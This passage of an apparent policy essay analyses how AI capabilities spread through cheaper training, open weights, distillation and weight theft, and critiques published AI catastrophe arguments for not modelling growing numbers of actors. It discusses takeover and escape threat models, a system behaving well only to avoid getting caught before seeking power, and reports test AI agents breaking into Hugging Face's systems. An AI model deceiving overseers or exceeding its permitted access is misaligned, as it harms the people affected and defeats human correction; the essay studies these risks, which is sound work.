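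A newer, cheaper model may match GPT-4's average score on ten benchmarks because it had more training on similar questions, and still lack some other GPT-4 ability that matters more for seeking power. Dangerous capabilities could therefore spread more slowly than high benchmark scores do. They could also spread faster if they are the ones developers most want to copy, such as writing software.

The sum covers only the final training run. A developer also pays staff, buys or creates data, and spends compute on experiments and failed runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often use a large part of their compute for experiments, and Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Once the final run is a small part of a project's cost, making it cheaper adds few new actors. If a small company needs $2 million for staff and data, its project costs $2.1 million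 when the run costs $100,000 and about $2 million when the run is almost free.

Followers can avoid some of these costs, however, because they do not have to repeat every experiment that failed for the leaders and can use the output of existing models as training data. These costs are therefore lower for a copy than for the original, though nobody has measured by how much.

The estimates also leave out most post-training compute. Scher believes post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of models in the data, but some newer models, such as Grok 4, used far more.

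Running the model costs money too. With a reasoning model, a developer can spend less on training while the user pays for the extra computation behind each answer. Scher thinks running costs matter little for catastrophic risk because the cost per task is usually small, and cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The commenter replied that current models are still far from posing such a risk, and that running costs are significant for the hardest tasks they can do today. If a system had to run many copies of itself continuously to gain power, the running costs could exclude some actors who could afford to train it.

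### How many models have passed each level

The number of models trained above a fixed level of compute has risen, as we would expect if training is getting cheaper and budgets are growing. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, only two models took more than 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, while developers released over 40 in 2023. By the rough estimate above, 10^23 FLOP now costs about as much as a year of one engineer's time.

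The same thing is happening at higher levels of training compute. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, compared with the 23 that Kumar and Manning started their forecast from. The first known model above 10^26 was Grok 3, in February 2025. Extrapolating current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning forecast 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 45 to 148. A constant growth rate between Epoch AI's two figures would give about 105 by then, so the forecasts agree reasonably well.

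These counts support the general view that AI capabilities are spreading, but we can't use them to determine which estimate of algorithmic progress is right, because they rise when developers spend more or chips get cheaper. As methods improve, the counts also leave out a growing number of capable models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP one year can be matched the next with less than 2 × 10^24. Any law with a fixed compute threshold will miss such models too.

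The counts are also incomplete because they cover only notable models. Epoch AI thinks the true number of models well below the frontier, where small actors are most likely to be, could easily be four times its projections. However, these are counts of models, not developers. One company can release several large models in a year, so 30 models above 10^26 FLOP could come from far fewer than 30 organisations.

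## How open weights add actors without new training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the cost of training no longer limits who can use it.

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would cost about $3 million at the chip prices and rough assumptions used earlier. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, K2.5 scores about the same as Grok 4, which xAI had released six months before and may have trained with over 80 times as much compute. Moonshot reached this capability cheaply, as companies behind the frontier often can, and everyone who has since downloaded K2.5 has it without paying for the training.

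### What a developer gives up

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, improve the model's safeguards when somebody gets around them, ban a customer or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it. Many open models come with licences that restrict their use, but the developer can't enforce a licence without finding out who is breaking it. Recipients can also train the model further, which can weaken or remove its safeguards.

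Suppose researchers discover, six months after a model's release, that it sometimes tries to break into other computers when it works unsupervised for several days. The developer can switch the model off that afternoon if it runs only on the developer's servers, but can only publish a warning if thousands of people have copies. Some of those people will keep using the model because they don't hear about the problem, don't believe it or don't want to give up a useful tool.

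Owners of an open-weight model may soon have different versions of it. If a hospital trains its copy on medical records and a games studio trains its copy to write dialogue, both change how the model behaves, perhaps in ways they didn't intend. The original developer's safety tests may no longer apply to either version. Releasing the weights therefore adds untested systems as well as new owners, even if all the owners mean well.

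Sharing weights privately is less drastic than releasing them openly. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading beyond a limited group, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

### Training a model and running one

Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) to train, but only a few to run. Two standard approximations explain much of the difference:

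training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

running compute ≈ 2 × N × T

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. D is the number of tokens in the training data, T is the number the model processes when somebody uses it, and N is the number of parameters (individual weights) it uses for each token.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open model from July 2025, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them to process each token. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. AISI lets a model process up to 100 million tokens in one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack. Qwen3-235B would need about 4.4 × 10^18 FLOP to process that many tokens, roughly a millionth of its training compute.

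Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the hardware normally has to hold all the parameters, including those the model isn't using. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, which is what a trillion parameters take up at eight bits each. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold such a model and a little working data.

Outsiders do run open-weight models that they did not train. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese company's model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on cloud servers with H200s and newer chips. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two tests.

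If each H200 rents for $3 an hour, the eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous use. A university department, a small company or a criminal group could afford that, and many individuals could afford a few days. Models with several trillion parameters need two or more such servers working together, which takes more skill and money, but a small company could still manage it.

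Most users don't need their own server, because hosting companies run open models for them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. A host can monitor its customers and cut them off, which restores some of the control that the developer gave up. But a customer refused by one host can try another or rent a server.

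Open models are often cheap to use, but so are some closed ones. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology news site, lists the November 2026 price of a million output tokens as $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and $10 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Among closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $50, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost the same as Kimi. Costs differed more in AISI's simulated attacks. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network.

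Smaller models can run on home computers. Google's Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion parameters, which take up roughly 16 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on a good gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. If that still holds, a capability that only one company has today could be on home computers by this time next year. But the finding is over a year old, and small models that match an older frontier model on short test questions may still do worse on long, complicated tasks.

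### How long open models take to catch up

The *lag* is the time from when any model first reaches a level of capability to when an open-weight model first does. Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index for hacking ability. AISI and CAISI run their own tests, and CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro a few weeks before GLM-5.2 came out. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures, which count the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

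| Measurement | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, general | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, general | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI, hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
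| AISI, hacking | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are low partly because it counts an open model as having caught up if it isn't clearly worse. For the 2026 estimate, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open model as matching an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

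The change from three and a half months to four is weak evidence that the gap between open and closed models is widening, since the method changed and the earlier estimate's interval extends to 5.3 months. The lag also varied widely among the models in the earlier average. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model when Meta released it in July 2024.

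AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer such tests. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

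Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, in coding ability. On a public set of programming problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 87% for Opus 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI kept private, the scores were 42% and 61%, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6.

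A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Some of that difference may arise because people who run private tests often use hosting companies, which sometimes run open models imperfectly.

Closed developers also have models that nobody outside can test yet. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. More recently, they estimate, about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. If a 114-day delay is added to a four-month lag, the developer has nearly eight months with a capability before an open model matches it. But people outside the company can't use the extra months to prepare unless they know the capability exists.

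It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They find that the time halved with each era, falling to 8.5 months in the second and 4.8 in the third. But the trend rests on only three data points, and the third depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, but six to match GPT-5.2, which came out soon afterwards. AISI's figures also fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Barry's later estimate is towards the top of AISI's newer range.

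Broader measures still show a gap that results on single tests can hide. By Z.ai's figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. On Barry's broader measure, GLM-5.3 was at least six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. It came 29th in a November ranking based on users' blind comparisons.

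Releasing a model's weights can spread a capability from one company to anyone with a server in under a year. By the estimates in the previous section, better chips and methods take between one and a half and nine years to make training a thousand times cheaper. This difference matters more for correction than whether the true lag is three months or ten.

How quickly capabilities spread through open weights depends on the choices of a few companies. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but offered Muse Spark only through its own servers at its launch in April 2026. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. If the companies behind the best open models stopped publishing weights, later capabilities would take longer to spread, but the weights already released would stay available.

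Past lags are also an unreliable guide to when open models will match the newest closed ones. AISI gives this warning about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still far behind that July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test included 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best closed models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

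### Copying outputs and stealing weights

Keeping weights private doesn't entirely stop other developers from getting a model's abilities, because they can distil it using only the access to its outputs that customers have. They still have to pay for a training run, and they get an imitation, so some abilities may not carry over. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. This would make sense if the original model's safeguards blocked most hacking requests, leaving few outputs to learn from. A company that distils a closed model and publishes the new model's weights gives everyone access to some of the closed model's capability.

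Someone who steals a model's weights gets the original model and doesn't have to wait for an open one to catch up. Sending a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and attackers might be able to extract them from the hardware even if the developer logs everything.

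Stealing model weights probably adds far fewer actors than publishing them, since a thief has reasons to keep the model private. But perhaps no one else will know who has the stolen model, and its developer may have judged it too dangerous to release.

### How much risk a release adds

Publishing weights has advantages, including for correction. Outside researchers can examine an open model much more thoroughly than one they can only send questions to, which makes its faults easier to find. Some of AISI's research on model transparency requires access to weights. But publishing the weights also makes the model harder to stop once somebody has found a fault.

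With an open model, users can also keep their data private, adapt the model to a particular job and rely on it not to change. This gives the leading companies less power over everyone else. If a handful of companies had the only capable models, other people would depend on their prices, rules and competence. An AI system that escaped from one of those companies might also meet few rivals of similar strength.

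Open models can also help with defence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The system that needed correcting belonged to a leading developer with closed models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

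Another argument for release is that a model should be judged only by the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. If a dozen similar models are already available, one more gives an attacker almost nothing.

OpenAI tried to measure the added risk before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, as a malicious owner might. Even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "high" risk level in both fields. Its biological capabilities exceeded those of existing open models only slightly, if at all. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

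OpenAI's test was stricter than most because it allowed for what owners might do to a model after release. CAISI, by contrast, tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place. But OpenAI was judging its own product. It also studied deliberate misuse, and a model that adds little to a malicious user's abilities could still seek power in ways its owner didn't intend.

Later open models are more capable. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on the Chrome test, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it in earlier tests. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected networks.

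In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Axios also reported in August that researchers at Dream had found open-source AI agents behind a real automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

Added risk can be a misleading measure when each release becomes the baseline for the next. On Epoch AI's index, the best open model scored about 142 in May 2025 and about 152 in April 2026. At least four other models set new records in between, and no release raised the record by more than four points. Someone who compared each model only with the one before it might have approved all of them, even though the total rise was larger than the difference between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

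The result also depends on whether the baseline includes closed models. If it does, an open model that trails the frontier may appear to add no capability, because some closed model can already do everything the open one can. But a closed model's developer can still switch it off, whereas with an open model, thousands of owners may each have to notice and stop a dangerous copy.

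## Whether published risk arguments model a growing number of actors

The chance of correction depends partly on how many owners a dangerous model has. We can ask four questions of anyone who has published an argument about AI catastrophe. Do they mention that more actors will become capable over time? Do they let the risk vary from year to year? Do they count actors? And does their account of correction depend on the date or the number of actors?

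An author can state that the number of actors will grow but leave that growth out of the calculation. Including it requires a rule for how ten more companies, or ten more years, would change the final probability.

Three of the arguments compared here give a probability of catastrophe or a formula for one. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his six premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines four probabilities in an equation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), derive theirs from the ways humanity might survive.

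The other four offer no overall figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the harms AI could do to whole societies according to who is responsible. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the deaths of almost everyone according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces how a local failure could grow into a permanent catastrophe.

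| Argument | Growth in capable actors | Time | Count of actors | Does correction change with time or the count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Stated outright | An end date, 2070 | None | In words, but not in the calculation |
| *AGI Ruin* | Stated outright | A deadline for the leader | Five followers after two years | No, because the first serious failure is fatal |
| Critch and Russell, first risk type | AI spreads through nearly every industry | The order of events in a story | None | In words: people must agree to shut systems down |
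| Critch and Tsimerman | Implied, as machines get cheaper | Dates in the stories | None, but actors sorted by type | They leave solutions out |
| Cappelen and colleagues, four survival routes | Implied, since a ban must cover the whole world | A few thousand years | None | In words, with time |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, main equation | None | A horizon, set outside the equation | None | No |
| Sienicki and Sienicki, capability–control gap | None | A variable, t | None | Control can change with time, but has no unit |

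### Where Carlsmith puts the extra actors

Carlsmith expects that once some actors can create APS systems, a growing number of others around the world will be able to as well, unless somebody works to prevent it. These actors will have different beliefs, values and incentives. Some will be too confident that their own system is safe, some will care more about profit than about harm to everyone else, and some will face no regulator or court that could penalise them. He compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. The first developer to release a system of doubtful safety may be the one who most underestimated its danger.

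The number of actors matters when safety depends on caution, because some actors in a large group will probably lack it. He doesn't claim that more actors always mean more risk. If safe systems turn out to be easy to build, a thousand developers may all build them without talking to each other.

He also writes that one decision to release a system may add very little danger, but small risks accumulate over time and across many actors. The combined behaviour of many systems could amount to a catastrophe that no single system caused. This argument could be expressed as a calculation using the number of actors and years, but he makes it only in words.

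Competition could increase the risk, because developers who spend less on safety may improve their systems faster. The least careful developers could then own the most powerful systems, and careful developers might cut back on safety to keep up. Carlsmith notes, however, that responsible developers often have more money and talent. Drug companies also race to be first, but regulation, legal liability and market pressure seem to have kept their safety standards from collapsing.

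Carlsmith also considers the number of actors when he discusses correction, which comes after dangerous systems are released. He can imagine a time when nearly all cautious developers know that certain systems are prone to seek power, but others use those systems anyway. These others might think the risk is lower, or accept more of it for money or power.

He makes the same point with a comparison to climate change, which he says remains unsolved partly because so many actors are involved, some of whom deny the evidence. A warning that convinces most people may therefore achieve little if the rest can carry on.

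He admits that the comparison is imperfect. Harm from AI might be more immediate and direct than harm from emissions, and easier to trace to its source, which would make correction easier. But open weights weaken the point about tracing, since a developer may not know who is running a copy of its model.

The measures he lists for spreading correction reach different numbers of people. A recall covers one company's product, a law covers one country, and an international agreement covers the countries that keep to it. He finds some encouragement in history. In 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear-armed countries by 2021 than there were, and his impression is that armies used chemical weapons less in the Second World War than in the First. These examples show restraint among many actors, but they mostly concern states, which are far fewer and easier to identify than people with copies of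 an open model.

Carlsmith also points out that one failure may set off another. A system that has behaved well only to avoid getting caught might seek power once other rogue systems have thrown society into disorder. In that case, the risks from a thousand owners' systems are not independent.

He concludes that lasting correction will probably require progress on at least one of the underlying causes, and he names the number of actors able to take the risk as one of them.

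### Can one probability absorb the growth?

Carlsmith then gives each premise a single probability for the whole period up to 2070. A critic could say that this leaves the growing number of actors out of the calculation, where it should have affected the result.

This is not a fair description of the damage premise, which he gives a 65% probability. His reasons include the large number of relevant actors, the wide differences in how cautious they are, and his pessimism about international coordination. He expects the less responsible actors to start using risky systems and the others to feel pressure to follow.

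The criticism has more force against the disempowerment premise. When he explains the 40%, he doesn't mention the number of actors, which he clearly used to estimate whether serious failures will happen, but perhaps not to estimate whether people could contain them.

Carlsmith could reply that a probability for a given date can account for growth in the number of actors without showing it. An engineer who gives a bridge a 70% chance of needing major repairs by 2040 may have allowed for increasing traffic, even if she publishes only the 70%. Carlsmith also warns that his figures are specifically for 2070 and would be higher for a later date.

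This reply is logically correct, but readers still can't tell whether a forecaster allowed for growth, and they can't update the forecast when they learn more about that growth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive in 2035 or 2065, given the earlier premises. One forecaster, who thinks spread matters a great deal, puts the disempowerment premise at 55% if the systems have 35 years to spread before 2070 and at 25% if they have only five. Another thinks spread makes no difference and puts it at 40% in both cases. Averaged over the two dates, both forecasters would publish 40%.

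If the systems do arrive in 2035, feasibility becomes certain. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the first forecaster's probability of catastrophe by 2070 becomes 10.9% and the second's becomes 7.9%. Someone who had seen only the original 40% couldn't have known which to expect. They would find it just as hard to work out what the 40% should become if open models started catching up with closed ones twice as fast.

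An estimate of the probability of harm by a given date also excludes any risk after that date. The same total could describe a danger that has passed by 2050 or one that is growing fastest in 2069. The second would need very different policies, because people would have to keep correcting dangerous systems long after the forecast ends.

A single overall estimate may still be no less accurate than a formula if the forecaster would have to guess all of the formula's inputs. Those inputs are the number of actors, each actor's chance of failure, and how correlated their failures are.

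Carlsmith suggests that splitting his argument into many more premises might be valuable, because it would show how many things have to go wrong together. Splitting the disempowerment premise by actor would instead show how many separate chances there are for failure, since a failure by any one actor might be enough. This would probably raise the estimate of a forecaster who had pictured only a few laboratories, but not of one who had already allowed for every actor.

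Carlsmith predicts that the number of actors will grow, explains why that is dangerous and uses it to support one of his probabilities. But he doesn't calculate how the risk changes as the number grows.

### A deadline set by the followers

Yudkowsky is more definite about the number of actors. He writes that two years after the leader gains the capability to destroy the world, "5 other actors will have the capability to destroy ...". He expects weaker and weaker actors, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, to reach that point as chips and algorithms improve. This is the access effect applied to a fixed and very dangerous level of capability.

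The figures seem to be illustrations, since he doesn't derive them. Elsewhere in the same list, he says the next actor might destroy the world after six months, one year, two years or three. Going from one capable actor to six in two years is about 2.4-fold growth a year. At that rate there would be 36 after four years, but he doesn't extend the sequence.

A figure of five followers in two years might be reasonable if each had to train its own model, but it would be far too low if one of them published its weights. Yudkowsky considers that an open-source project might be among the followers, but he pictures it building its own system.

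The growing number of actors plays a different role in Yudkowsky's argument than in Carlsmith's. Yudkowsky believes that a misaligned system above a certain level of capability would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. He thinks people can correct weaker systems, but have to get a sufficiently dangerous one right on the first try. More actors limit how long the leader has to act, but they don't make correction harder at that level, because Yudkowsky already thinks it's impossible.

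He argues that the leader can't escape this limit by being careful. If it builds only a weak and safe system, somebody else will later build a strong one. If all the powerful actors agree to hold back, weaker ones will eventually catch up, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide.

Yudkowsky concludes that while only one or a few actors have dangerously powerful AI systems, they must use them for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. He gives the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, to indicate roughly how powerful the leader's system would have to be and not as a proposal. If the act worked, there would be no new actors whose systems needed correcting. Only the leader would have to correct its system, and it would have to do so once, before anyone else built a dangerous one.

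This conclusion depends heavily on the claim that a single failure is fatal. If early failures are survivable, as Carlsmith expects, people can learn from them, and the growing number of actors affects how often people must contain a new failure. Yudkowsky's claim about growth could be right even if his claim about the first failure is wrong. But he doesn't give a way to calculate how much safer the world would be with two followers instead of five, or with four years instead of two.

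### Harm that belongs to no single actor

In the arguments covered so far, the danger comes from actors who each have a system that might get out of control. Critch and Russell begin their classification with a case in which no company, army or other unified group is mainly responsible.

One published risk argument uses the 2010 "flash crash" as its real example. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage, so correction succeeded even though many actors were involved. But stock trades pass through exchanges, where people can intervene centrally, and there is no equivalent for copies of a model on thousands of private servers.

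The problem in their fictional example is harder to correct. Researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing companies turn it into software that helps managers run their businesses. The software gradually replaces the managers. Nearly all the companies that insist on keeping human workers automate or close, because they can't match the prices of those that don't.

Some of the automated companies mine materials, while others build, transport or manufacture things. Together they become a "production web" that needs nothing from the rest of the economy. Eventually the web uses up farmland, water and oxygen that people need. By the time everyone agrees that it is harmful, people depend on it for basic necessities. Even in the best case, shutting it down causes decades of economic disruption.

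In the story, the algorithm spread while it was still useful, so its early users had little reason to object. At no point could a laboratory have noticed one rogue system and switched it off. Critch and Russell blame corporate competition and people's failure to agree on when to slow down and by how much.

Checking actors one at a time can miss this kind of harm. Each company might test its own software and find that it does what the company wants, while the harm comes from trade between companies. If so, correction needs somebody who can watch the whole group and change how its members deal with each other. Critch and Russell call for regulation of this kind, and point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which protects people from amounts of lead in food too small for any consumer to notice in a single meal.

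The story describes a world with many actors but doesn't show whether a hundred automated companies would be more dangerous than ten. It also gives no probability that people will reach agreement in time.

Critch and Tsimerman point out that TASRA doesn't treat the number of people involved in a catastrophe as a variable. Their own classification comes a little closer. It separates killings that nobody intended from those intended by states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. Every case fits at least one of these five categories, so humanity survives only if it avoids them all.

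This requirement applies to every type of actor. It isn't enough for governments never to use AI for mass killing if a company or a small group does. But the categories stay the same however many actors there are, so they don't distinguish a world in which ten people have the means to kill everyone from one in which ten million do.

The accompanying stories show how falling costs matter. Capable robots become cheaper and easier to build, and a robotics company uses its own machines and public information to make a biological weapon without anyone noticing. However, the three categories in which people intend to kill mostly concern malicious use, which the correction premise doesn't cover.

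Critch and Tsimerman also leave out solutions on purpose, because any way of preventing these events gives somebody the power to prevent them, and people disagree about who should have that power. Their argument therefore includes no correction step that could change with the number of actors.

### Surviving for thousands of years

Cappelen and colleagues ask what would have to go right. They consider four routes to survival:

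- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these routes is enough. To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues take the routes in order and ask how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed. In a footnote to the preprint, they compare this to being stranded on an island that two boat companies might visit. Someone stranded there needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't. For illustration, if each of the four routes had a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones failed, the risk would be 1 in 16.

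The article looks ahead a few thousand years, though it says its arguments could also apply to shorter periods. Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the article, that the article's premises therefore need to be read with this time limit in mind. A route to survival that fails after fifty years would not count. The time limit does not settle whether each route must also work for every actor.

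A technical plateau would automatically constrain careless and careful developers alike, since they face the same scientific barriers. It would have to come from more than high costs, because falling costs would eventually remove a barrier that was only financial. Cappelen and colleagues discuss whether larger language models will stop improving or run out of human-written data. They suggest that such problems may be better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few thousand years.

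In the published argument, a cultural plateau would require the whole world to agree to a ban, even though each actor would gain from breaking it. The ban would also have to be an equilibrium, meaning it remains stable over time.

If alignment were the only protection, it would have to work for every extremely powerful system. In practice, people could combine it with oversight. If 990 out of 1,000 owners had systems with safe goals, people would only need to find and disable the other ten owners' systems.

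Oversight is the route closest to correction. Cappelen and colleagues argue that arbitrarily powerful systems would require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, but that there are limits to how reliable people can make them. The required reliability therefore rises as systems become more capable, and it also rises with the number of dangerous systems. If people catch 99.9% of dangerous systems, they have about a 1% chance of missing at least one out of ten, and they should expect to miss about ten out of 10,000.

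A single probability that oversight works has to cover both of these situations. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of human-level AI systems run much of the economy and control weapons, and they think this could be dangerous even without superintelligence. But they are counting systems rather than actors, and one company could own all of those systems.

They also note that the chance of survival depends on whether the weaknesses in the four routes are independent, and argue that each route faces its own challenge. The spread of capability seems to be an exception. It increases the number of people who must be persuaded to accept a ban and the number who must be watched under oversight, so it could defeat both routes.

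Their method can deal with this if forecasters use it carefully. When they estimate the chance that oversight works after a ban has failed, they should imagine a world in which many actors are building powerful AI. But as with Carlsmith, the published probability wouldn't show whether they had done so.

Time has a clearer effect on the argument made by Cappelen and colleagues. Replying to critics, they defend their worries about alignment partly on the grounds that it would have to last a very long time. Over thousands of years, they say, even nation states pose a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe. They accept, then, that something can look safe for a long time and still be likely to fail eventually, but they don't say how quickly the risk grows.

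### Equations that contain time

*The Economics of p(doom)* is about transformative AI, which would change the economy on a very large scale. Its equation is:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. After a takeover there are two paths to doom, with probabilities that depend on p₃ and p₄. Humanity avoids both only if the AI is well aligned and also corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. We can rewrite the equation to show this:

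p(doom) = p₁p₂ × [1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]

Users of the equation also have to choose a time horizon, T. A longer horizon should increase p₁, because it leaves more time for transformative AI to arrive, and it could increase the other probabilities too. But T doesn't appear in the equation, so users have to decide how much each probability changes. The number of actors doesn't appear either. Users could account for it by raising p₂ when more companies are able to build such an AI, but the equation would still produce a result if they forgot to.

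The argument here treats correction as depending on whether the AI accepts it, and leaves out whether anyone is in a position to try. An open-weight model might let people switch it off, but its owner might see no reason to do so.

Sienicki and Sienicki do put time into their equation:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the ability of AI systems at time t to do things with serious consequences. C_control(t) stands for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. The gap between the two, G(t), widens when capability grows faster than control. A wider gap isn't necessarily dangerous, because control may have started well ahead of capability.

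Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can yet subtract one from the other. Sienicki and Sienicki call the gap conceptual shorthand and don't use it to estimate a probability.

It isn't obvious where the spread of a capability would enter this equation. Suppose the frontier stands still for five years while the number of actors with a frontier model grows from 3 to 3,000. If C_AI measures the best system that exists, it doesn't change, so C_control would have to fall, because regulators with the same staff and legal powers would have a thousand times as many actors to watch. If C_AI measures the total capability in use, it rises. Either definition could make sense, but someone has to choose one before the gap can represent a growing number of actors.

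To include growth in the number of actors, a forecaster would need to know how many capable actors there are each year and how much risk each new one adds. Data on training costs and open weights help estimate the number of actors. The added risk is harder to estimate because it depends on how careful the newcomers are and whether their systems fail for the same reasons as everyone else's.

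## When a one-time correction becomes a continuing requirement

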